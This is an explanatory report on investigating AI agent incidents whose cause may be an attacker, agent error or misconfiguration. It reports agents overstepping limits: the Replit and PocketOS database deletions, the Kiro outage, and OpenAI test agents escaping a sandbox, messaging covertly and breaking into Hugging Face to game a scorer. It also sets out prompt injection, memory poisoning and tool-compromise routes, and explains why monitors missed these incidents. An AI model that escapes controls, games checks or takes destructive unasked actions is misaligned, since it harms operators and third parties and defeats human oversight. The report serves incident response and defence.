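# Responding to AI agent incidents when an attack may look self-inflicted: how security, operations, finance, legal and the board work together

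## What is an agentic incident, and why can an attack look self-inflicted?

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools such as email, databases or payment systems. Companies use agents to pay suppliers, change customer records, sort support requests and run software. An agentic incident is harm, or a near miss, that comes from an agent's actions, whatever caused them. An attacker may have steered the agent, the agent may have misjudged its task, or an employee may have set it up badly. In all these cases, the harmful actions usually run through the agent's valid account and stay within the permissions the company gave it. An attack can therefore look self-inflicted, because the loss appears to come from the company's own decision, error or faulty system.

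### How an agent works

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the usual parts of an agentic AI system. The central part is a large language model, which is trained on text and produces text in reply. The other parts are the tools the model can call, outside data sources, a memory and planning software.

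The software gives the model text called the context, which contains the company's instructions, the document at hand, notes from memory and the results of earlier actions. The model replies with a next action, such as looking up a supplier. The software carries out that action under the agent's account, adds the result to the context and repeats the process until the task is finished. An agent's answer can therefore move money or delete files before anyone has read it, unlike a chatbot's answer, which goes to a person who can ignore it.

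This loop also affects how agentic incidents unfold. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report of an attack on an agent should contain. It notes that an older AI system may fail on a single input and output, whereas an agent fails over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory reads. Every component may perform as expected while the fault lies in how they interact.

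### An invented example

In an invented example, a company's accounts-payable agent reads invoices, keeps suppliers' bank details current and sends payments. Between 12:00 and 14:00, it pays 24 invoices of $40,000 each, $960,000 in total, using supplier bank details it has just changed. A clerk notices at 14:00. The company can switch the agent off, but running without it costs $20,000 an hour.

The clerk opens the log and finds nothing technically irregular. The agent edited bank details and paid invoices, and it had permission to do both.

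### What a security operations team does

A security operations team watches a company's systems for signs of attack and deals with the attacks it finds. A company may employ its own team or hire an outside one. Incident handlers confirm that an incident has happened, gather and analyse evidence, limit the damage, look for root causes and get systems running again, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

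The usual order is to prepare, detect, respond and recover. During preparation, the company writes its policies, learns what systems and risks it has and puts safeguards in place. Detection means finding a possible attack and analysing it. The response includes containment, which is any measure that limits further harm, from blocking one tool to shutting the agent down. Recovery restores what the incident damaged. In the payment example, preparation might have included a cap on what the agent can pay in an hour. The clerk detects the problem at 14:00. The response starts with deciding whether to stop the agent, and recovery means correcting the bank details and resuming normal payments.

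All of this assumes that somebody has recognised a security problem. Nelson and colleagues define "adverse events" as any events with a bad consequence, whatever the cause, including power failures and natural disasters. Their guide covers only the cybersecurity ones, and all seven of its example incidents involve an attacker. So somebody has to identify an unexplained run of payments as a possible security problem before incident handlers look at it. If the finance department reads the log as showing its own mistake, it may correct the records, complain to the software supplier and never call security.

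### Five routes to adversarial control

Adversarial control means that an outsider or an insider steers the agent. The routes differ mainly in where the attacker gets in.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will process, and the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV asking for approval, and the model treats it as an instruction.

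Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, an older software flaw in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and data differently, and a properly written query keeps them apart. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whatever its source. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that outside content, tool outputs, memory entries and the user's instructions all share one context. David C therefore doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf.

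Models differ in how often they follow untrusted instructions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran five models through them. In the 43 rebuilds that depended on an untrusted instruction, the share of runs that ended in harm ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 28% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A company with a resistant model has a smaller problem, but it still can't rule out this kind of attack after a loss. In the payment example, the instruction would be in an invoice or a supplier's email, and the log would show only the agent's routine actions of opening a document, changing a record and making a payment.

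An attacker who alters an agent's notes from earlier tasks, or the documents it retrieves, can cause harm later without being in the system at the time. Traditional data poisoning tampers with the material used to train a model, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent's data can also be corrupted while the agent is running. They describe two ways this can make an investigation harder. The manipulated text may be gone by the time the incident is over, or the attacker may plant it bit by bit over so long a period that the early logs have expired. The six months for which EU law requires companies to keep certain logs may therefore be too short. A false note saying that a supplier has changed banks would produce the noon payments, and the log would show the agent consulting its own records.

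A backdoored model is one that somebody has altered so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. The company installs it without knowing this. The attack leaves even less evidence in the day's documents, because the invoice that set off the payments might contain no instruction, only a detail that means nothing to a human reader.

An attacker can compromise a tool that the agent uses. The six agencies describe a scenario close to the payment example, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Because a trusted identity performed the actions, the audit logs "appear legitimate" and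 the organisation detects the attack late. Attackers can also publish malicious tools under names that resemble real ones. In the 13 rebuilds by Wang and colleagues with a malicious or altered component, 49% to 73% of runs ended in harm, depending on the model. This is far more than for injected instructions, presumably because an agent has little reason to doubt a tool that its own company installed.

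An attacker who steals an agent's credentials doesn't need to trick its model. Agents prove their identity to other systems with secret keys or tokens, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal these when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or guard them poorly. The thief can then send payment orders directly, and every entry will be recorded under the agent's name, even though the agent may have done nothing. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, attackers much prefer phishing, credential theft and tampering with suppliers' software to sophisticated attacks on models. The studies behind that claim date from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer companies had agents to attack, but a stolen key is still worth checking for early.

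An insider may need none of these. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious employee asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, which destroys part of the evidence. Its permissions allow the deletion, even though the employee has no right to request it.

### Why the log looks like ordinary work

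Access controls settle one question, which is whether this account may perform this action. For the accounts-payable agent the answer was yes every time. An ordinary audit log then records the account, the action and the time. It seldom records which of the many pieces of text in the context tipped the model towards the action, and that is where the difference between a theft and a blunder lies. (When the key was stolen, the difference lies in who sent the order, and the name in the log is simply wrong.)

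In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, an article from the security company TrendAI, Park describes an agent that copies secret login tokens from a company's database into a public comment thread. The agent uses its own service account and approved tools, and no alert fires. Firewalls scan for hostile code, but the attack arrived as a harmless-looking support ticket. Permission rules controlled which database tables the agent could open, but didn't distinguish among the rows inside them. TrendAI has an interest in making existing defences look weak, but the six agencies, which have nothing to sell, take much the same view of the logs in their procurement scenario.

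A log can also be confusing when there was no attacker. The agencies describe a payment error that arises when several agents share a job, with one planning, another retrieving information and another executing. Each keeps only part of the record, so it is hard to work out afterwards which component or design choice caused the error. Storing the whole context of every run would make this easier, but the clerk at 14:00 may have only the list of transactions.

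### Three causes of the same damage

The $960,000 could have been misdirected because an adversary steered the agent by any of the routes above, or because the agent did something nobody had asked it to do. Suppose its task was to clear overdue invoices, some payments bounced, and it replaced the bank details with others from an old file to make the payments go through. The agencies give a comparable example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a real and much larger case, in which the company's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and took actions at odds with their assigned tasks.

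The mechanism can be ordinary. Wang and colleagues mention an assistant, OpenClaw, whose user had told it to suggest deletions, not make them. The assistant lost that instruction when it condensed its context to save space, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

Alternatively, people may have configured or instructed the agent badly. An employee might have uploaded a spreadsheet with the bank details in the wrong rows and told the agent to apply it, and the agent did exactly that. People can also blame an agent for something it did not do. Wang and colleagues cite a headline saying that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the loss to human error.

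These causes can combine, and perhaps usually do. In July 2025, with no attacker involved, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent overstepped, because the user had repeatedly told it to make no changes without permission. But people had also given it credentials for the live database, which its development work shared with the public site.

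Wang and colleagues tested how much this arrangement mattered by running the software's tests on the production database in one setup and on a temporary database in another. Models wiped the production records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs with the temporary one. This is good evidence that the shared database was a cause of the deletion. It doesn't rule out fault in the agent, because about half of the runs with the shared database ended without damage.

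Attacks can also exploit bad configuration. If hidden text in an invoice set off the noon payments, it worked only because the company let one agent both change bank details and pay into them, with no second person involved. Catalogues of incidents tend to leave out such combinations. Wang and colleagues, for instance, give each incident a single root cause, the one closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the task was unclear. That rule is sensible for counting incidents, but responders who adopted it would stop at the first cause they found, which is more likely to be a careless permission than a planted instruction because the permission is easier to find.

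### What counts as a control incident

In October 2026 US agencies gave uninstructed failures an official name, "control incident". NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint document with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that sets out ten voluntary practices, uses the term for occurrences in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". These are the measures that the operator, the organisation running the agent, uses to set the scope of the task or secure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

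According to a footnote to the definition, actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model are not control incidents, because they count as instructed by the attacker. In a second footnote, the agencies compare the control incident with NIST's older concept of a cybersecurity incident, an event that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority" or breaks the law or security policy. The AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, but a control incident can also fall outside the cyber domain. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

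The agencies write mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and add only that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. If the accounts-payable agent falls under the definitions, they sort the payment example like this:

| What lay behind the noon payments | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice steered the agent | No, an adversary instructed it | Yes |
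| The agent replaced the bank details unasked | Yes, if this was significant and crossed the company's limits | Possibly, since it altered records without authority |
| An employee told the agent to apply a faulty spreadsheet | No, the operator instructed it | Probably not, unless someone broke a security policy |

Incidents are harder to classify when an agent goes further than the attacker asked. According to the footnote, injected actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, so the term could still cover these cases. If the hidden text requested one payment and the agent extended the change to 23 other invoices by itself, the event could arguably be called both an attack and a control incident.

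The clerk's log fits every row of the table. Whether the company has had a control incident depends on whether anyone instructed the agent, which it can't know until it finds the cause. Yet companies tend to have a separate playbook (a written sequence of steps, decisions and contacts) for each type of incident. If the company waits for the right label before opening a playbook, the agent will make another payment every five minutes, and if it chooses a label by appearance, it will probably choose "our own mistake". It can already use the term "agentic incident" at 14:00, because the term applies whatever the cause.

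## How often is there an attacker, and how has the cause been misjudged?

In the most detailed public count so far, more than half of the AI incidents relevant to companies had no attacker. A clerk who assumes the noon payments were the company's own mistake therefore has some evidence for it. But the count doesn't make an attack unlikely in that case, because it misses attacks that nobody noticed and covers mostly other kinds of damage.

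### What the counts cover

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the security company Cyera, screened 7,246 public reports of AI incidents. The reports ran from September 2023 to May 2026 and came from incident databases, the security press, AI safety research and online forums. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and grouped the records before a manual review. The study verified 344 incidents as relevant to companies. In 188 of these (55%), an autonomous AI system did harm directly in a company's production systems (the live ones that staff and customers rely on) with no attacker involved.

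Halamish and Tokarev don't describe the 156 of the 344 incidents that fall outside their group of 188, so we can't assume that all 156 were attacks. An incident entered the group only if the system was autonomous, the harm occurred directly in production and there was no attacker. Failing any one of these tests was enough to exclude it. The 156 might therefore include cases where a chatbot gave a customer bad advice or an agent wrecked a test system.

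The count of 188 incidents is rough. The article sorts them into 59 failures of access control, 22 exposures of data and 137 cases of real-world damage, which add up to 218. Some incidents may fall into two categories, but the article doesn't say so. It also gives 19 cases of financial harm in its text but 10 in its chart. A few examples don't seem to belong in a list of damage by autonomous agents. For instance, a Sears customer service chatbot's records were in a publicly accessible database, which sounds like an ordinary configuration error by people. Still, the count would have to be very wrong for failures without an attacker to be rare.

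Cyera sells data security software, and the article recommends that type of control for agents, so the company gains if readers think agents are dangerous. It would also gain if the article reported many attacks, so its interest probably affects how alarming the article is more than how it divides incidents between attacks and failures.

Public databases don't establish the split between attacks and self-inflicted incidents either. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents. A typical entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, lists the severity, the type of harm, the industry and the people affected. It has no field for the cause or for an attacker, and an AI system wrote its summary. The AI Incident Database gathers press articles about each event. Someone would have to read the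 entries and judge the cause of each, which is roughly what Cyera did. Cyera drew on both databases, so they can't be used to check its result independently.

Surveys can pick up incidents that never reached the press. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals for *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, and 65% reported at least one incident related to an AI agent in the previous year. The consequences included data exposure (61%), disruption to operations (43%) and financial losses (35%). Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The announced results don't separate incidents with an attacker from those without one.

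In a survey for another vendor, Zenity, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found a lower figure, with 47% of respondents reporting a security incident involving an agent in the past year. It also found that 53% of organisations had had agents exceed their intended permissions. The gap between 65% and 47% can't reliably separate attacks from agents' own mistakes, because the two surveys used different questions and respondents may have counted such mistakes as security incidents.

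### Why hijackings go missing

All these figures depend on somebody having recognised the attacker. Staff notice a missing database within minutes, but they may not notice for weeks that a hijacked agent has paid a fake supplier. When they do, the log shows routine work, so the company may record the payment as its own mistake. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Such an organisation is unlikely to be better at telling whether an attacker is steering an agent.

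The same thing happens with simpler automation. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), which covers more than 750 investigations by the company's Unit 42 team, describes attackers who obtained valid access tokens through a compromised sales tool and used them to enter customer databases. The traffic resembled the tool's normal activity. One victim later reviewed its systems and found nearly 100 other outside connections to the same database, many of them dormant, unmonitored or belonging to former employees.

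An example with invented numbers shows how much this could distort a count. Suppose companies have 100 agentic incidents, of which 60 are failures and 40 are hijackings. They notice 54 of the failures but only 20 of the hijackings, and they mistake 10 of those 20 for failures. Their records contain 64 failures and 10 hijackings, so attackers appear to account for 14% of incidents when the true share is 40%. Nobody can correct Cyera's count or the surveys for this error, because the real detection rates are unknown.

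Other errors make attacks seem more common than they are. A company can quietly repair a small failure, whereas security vendors publish the attacks they find, partly as advertising. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, Andy Piazza, a director there, says that AI-enabled attacks look more prominent in media coverage than in practice. He was talking about criminals who use AI, but hijacked agents probably attract the same attention. Uncounted hijackings may well be the larger error, since thieves have good reason to stay hidden, but no data prove it.

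For the clerk, the type of damage matters more than the overall share. Of Cyera's 137 cases of real-world damage, 65 were deletions, mostly by coding agents that could run destructive commands without asking anyone. The financial cases were largely runaway computing bills and losses by trading agents. In the case closest to the payment example, a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to close a cryptocurrency position, and reported that it also moved about 1,446 USDT, a currency pegged to the dollar, between two of the user's own wallets. So an agent can move money unasked, but that money stayed with its owner, and none of the cases that Halamish and Tokarev describe has an agent sending money to a stranger's new account. The 55% is therefore probably too reassuring for a company that finds misdirected payments, because outsiders have more to gain from changing bank details than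 from deleting a database.

### Cases with an attacker

Some incidents can't be classified as either having an attacker or not. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, the victim had an intruder but no human attacker.

In May 2026 an attacker took cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The attack needed both Grok, which could post publicly on X, and Bankrbot, a trading bot that carried out orders it found in Grok's posts.

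BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* explains that the attacker first sent the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer tools. The attacker then sent Grok a message in Morse code. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse* reports that Grok translated the message into plain English and tagged Bankrbot in its reply. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and sent the tokens. The attacker never stole a key. Bankr, the bot's operator, says about 80% of the money has come back and the rest is in dispute.

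The attacker's message had disappeared from X by the time CryptoSlate tried to read it. People could still piece the theft together because much of it, including Grok's reply, had happened in public. A company whose agent received such a message in a private mailbox might be left with only the payment order, which would look valid.

It is less certain that a payment scam reported by the security company Zscaler in July 2026 caused real losses. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as documentation for programming software. The attackers filled the page with search terms so that coding agents looking for help would find it. Outside the visible part of the page, they placed instructions for agents that read the page's code. These told the agent to fix an error by buying a $3 licence, by card or in cryptocurrency. A buyer who paid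 in cryptocurrency received a fake key.

Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on the site with 26 models. Four paid (two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models), though no real money moved. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. Its article does not confirm that any victim's agent paid. But the OECD entry on the same campaign reports "financial losses" and classes the harm as realised, so a count based on the database would include a theft that the entry's main source doesn't show.

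Even so, the scam is a good example of an attack that would look self-inflicted. A finance department that found the charge would see that a coding agent had bought a cheap software licence during a coding task. At worst, it would blame whoever had given the agent a payment card.

Insiders can be harder to classify. Palo Alto Networks describes an employee who used their employer's AI assistant to prepare a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a system until it stops working. Investigators established from forensic evidence that the employee asked the assistant about internal systems, had it write the attack script and got its help with errors. The employee didn't need to trick the assistant with hidden text or steal an account. The report doesn't say that the assistant ran the script, so this is a case of a person attacking with an agent's help, and a weaker precedent for an agent that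 does the damage itself. The report also omits the company's name, the date and the loss.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found that some login details didn't match. To fix this, it looked for a key that would let it delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command. Nine seconds later, the live data and the backups stored on the same volume were gone.

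PocketOS had created that key to manage web addresses. Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete data. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental offices had no record of. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The evidence that no attacker was involved is Crane's account and the agent's own explanation. When Crane asked why it had deleted the data, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken its safety rules. This reply is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model generates explanations as it does any other text, from what is in its context, which here included an angry question about a deletion. The model could have written much the same reply if planted text had caused the deletion.

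Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. The command came with a valid key, and Railway's system carried it out as it would have for a person or an automated script. A thief with the key could have sent the same command. Neither account mentions a ransom demand or a search for an attacker, and it is hard to see what an outsider would gain by wiping car bookings. A failure by the agent is therefore by far the best explanation, although nobody appears to have tested it against the possibility of an attack.

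The two accounts differ on how far PocketOS was at fault. Abdelwahab says Railway offered narrower keys, but admits the process for creating a key didn't make that choice obvious. The accounts also differ on the damage, because Railway later recovered all the data. The deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, but Railway had kept separate backups off site. Railway has since changed its system so that a deletion sent this way can be undone within 48 hours.

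Later accounts still repeat the first version of the story without the correction. A month later, Halamish and Tokarev wrote that the agent had deleted the database and its backups, and didn't mention the recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Crane gave 30 hours as the time spent waiting for Railway to say whether it could recover the data, and customers were already working again by then, with gaps in their records. Counts that rely on early reports include such errors, and would also include an error about the cause.

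### The disputed Kiro outage

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a 13-hour interruption followed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said Kiro had decided it was best to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in.

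Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second outage involving AI tools "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event was elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS.

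These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon didn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The Financial Times reported that the agent had the same permissions as the engineer and that the engineer didn't need a second person's approval. The agent could have made a bad choice that a badly configured role allowed. In the Replit deletion, too, the agent overstepped and had overly broad access.

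Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a reason to blame the settings. Outsiders can't question the unnamed employees or read the internal review of the outage. After the outage, AWS required a second person to review access to production systems. This doesn't show which side is right, because a second reviewer could catch an agent's bad plan as easily as an engineer's excessive permissions. The Decoder thinks the requirement fits poorly with the claim of simple user error, though a second reviewer is a normal remedy for user error too.

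Neither side suggested an attacker was involved; they publicly disagreed only about whether to blame the agent or the people. Cyera lists the outage as an agent's decision, while a researcher who accepted Amazon's account would list it as human error. The share of incidents with an attacker would be the same either way.

### Triton: an attack that looked like a fault

People misjudged the causes of incidents before AI agents existed. In June 2017 a safety system shut down a petrochemical plant on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, which Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) names as Petro Rabigh. Such a system is a separate set of computers that stops the equipment when conditions become dangerous. Attackers had got into these computers with malicious software, later called Triton, and a flaw in the attackers' code set off the shutdown.

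The plant shut down on a Saturday evening, when only a skeleton crew was at work. The investigation included a mechanical and engineering analysis, according to CyberScoop (2019). According to a press article reposted by InfoSec News, the plant's staff and advisers wrongly blamed the shutdown on a mechanical glitch. The plant restarted with the attackers still in its network.

On 4 August two emergency shutdown systems took part of the plant offline again. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware* recounts that engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. This time the investigators looked beyond the machinery. E&E News reports that they found strange traffic from the office network to workstations that the plant normally kept isolated. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread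 Than Publicly Known* reports that the attackers had infected six engineering systems.

Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the August shutdown, told a conference in 2019 that the scope of the June investigation had been "insufficient" and that a wider one could have prevented the second shutdown. He also said that Schneider Electric, which made the safety system, had failed to identify the June event as an attack. Gutmanis was judging with hindsight, since he arrived after the second shutdown had made an attack easier to suspect. But the June investigators only had to check the safety system's computers and network as well as the machinery, which they could have done without assuming there was an attacker.

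The error gave the attackers about two more months inside the plant. It probably also led to the second shutdown, which MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, lists as a loss of productivity and revenue. The physical danger was far more serious than the financial loss. The attackers had access to the equipment meant to prevent explosions and gas leaks. If they had disabled it and then made other machinery malfunction, people could have died. The plant escaped largely by luck, because the same flawed code that exposed the attackers in June exposed them again in August.

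### CrowdStrike: a fault that looked like an attack

On 19 July 2024, Windows computers at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world crashed within hours of one another, and many people suspected a cyberattack. The cause was a faulty update that CrowdStrike, a security company, had sent to its own protective software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and its chief executive, George Kurtz, said publicly the same day that this was neither a security incident nor a cyberattack. Withdrawing the update didn't fix computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many by hand.

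The outage was enormously expensive, but very little of the expense can have come from the mistaken suspicion of an attack. CrowdStrike knew what it had changed and said so quickly, which left most organisations little time to act on the wrong theory. An organisation that did might have isolated its crashed computers and preserved them as evidence, delaying a repair that often took only minutes per machine. The company in the payment example would remain uncertain for longer, since no supplier is likely to announce the cause on the same day.

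After the outage began, criminals sent phishing emails to CrowdStrike's customers and offered them fake repair tools containing malware. An organisation that sent its security team home on hearing that an attack had not caused the outage would have been badly placed to stop them.

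## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face responded without knowing who the attacker was. The agents had already caused an outage and set off alerts at OpenAI, where staff treated both as problems with a test. The companies did not discover that they were investigating the same incident until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion.

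### What the agents were doing

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The company had switched off safeguards that normally block such work so that it could find the limit of the models' skill. It ran the agents in an isolated test environment and intended each to work alone.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

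Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI counted 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service. Agents also got out of the test environment and onto the internet, where about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

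Investigators disagree about why the agents broke in. Both companies concluded that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make a false solution pass. They drew on the agents' recorded reasoning, which Hugging Face didn't have. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Under the definitions that US agencies published in October, the event looks like a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face.

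### The timeline

All times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Staff trace an alert to a running test and let it continue |
| 5–7 July | | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service. They repair it and resume the tests |
| 8 July | | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July | The first action it later reconstructs takes place at 02:28, before the agents are inside its systems | |
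| 11 July | Agents extract secrets at 04:38 and run their own commands at 16:07 | |
| 13 July | Staff cut network access. The last recorded action is at 14:14 | |
| 16 July | Discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker | |
| 17 July | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July | | An alert at 12:03 reports odd activity on internal systems. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Confirms it has already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and makes the connection |
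| 21 July | | Discloses that its models were responsible |

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's estimate that it recovered about 17,600 actions over the four and a half days from 9 to 13 July. That total includes actions outside Hugging Face. According to *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), the agents first took over a machine elsewhere on the internet to use as a base, and spent only about two and a half days in Hugging Face's own systems. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) reports that the busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions.

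The total is a minimum because it includes only what Hugging Face could recover, partly from logs that the agents had left on the outside machine. Hugging Face's timeline shows the agents in full control of that machine at 04:01 on 9 July, but the first confirmed instance in OpenAI's timeline is at 11:34. OpenAI may lack the earlier records.

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem to relate to the tests.

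### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had at least three chances to act before the agents got into Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found a message board there too, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. The staff may have thought the run was working as planned, since a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

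The third warning looked like an operational fault. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked out the internal service. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised account and signs that someone had gained administrator rights. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight the agents were on the internet again.

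The repair had fixed the damaged service but hadn't addressed the agents' behaviour. Responders had found the message board eight days earlier, but OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about it or see why it mattered. The company therefore had much of the information it needed, but it was spread across different teams.

The alert on Sunday 19 July came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created a new administrator account. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the research model or closely related models, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

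OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also says its new monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is easier to make with hindsight, and Wijk and colleagues didn't examine OpenAI's response. The account of the missed warnings also comes only from OpenAI, but it is more credible because it embarrasses the company.

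### Why Hugging Face's alerts reached nobody in time

Hugging Face's security tools detected the intrusion. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that an AI-based tool linked signals from several systems but misjudged how serious they were, so it didn't alert the on-call staff. noze's summary says that nobody put the signals together while the attack was running. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) fits ZenML's version better, because it says that linking the signals exposed the intrusion.

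The agents broke in on a Saturday. The following Thursday, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so people probably began to respond on Monday, about two days after the break-in. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

Much of the activity also resembled normal automation. The agents got in by uploading datasets, which Hugging Face's systems process automatically all day. They used real credentials that other people had left exposed, and passed commands and results through public websites and Hugging Face datasets. Such traffic rarely triggers an alarm because companies have good reasons to trust these services.

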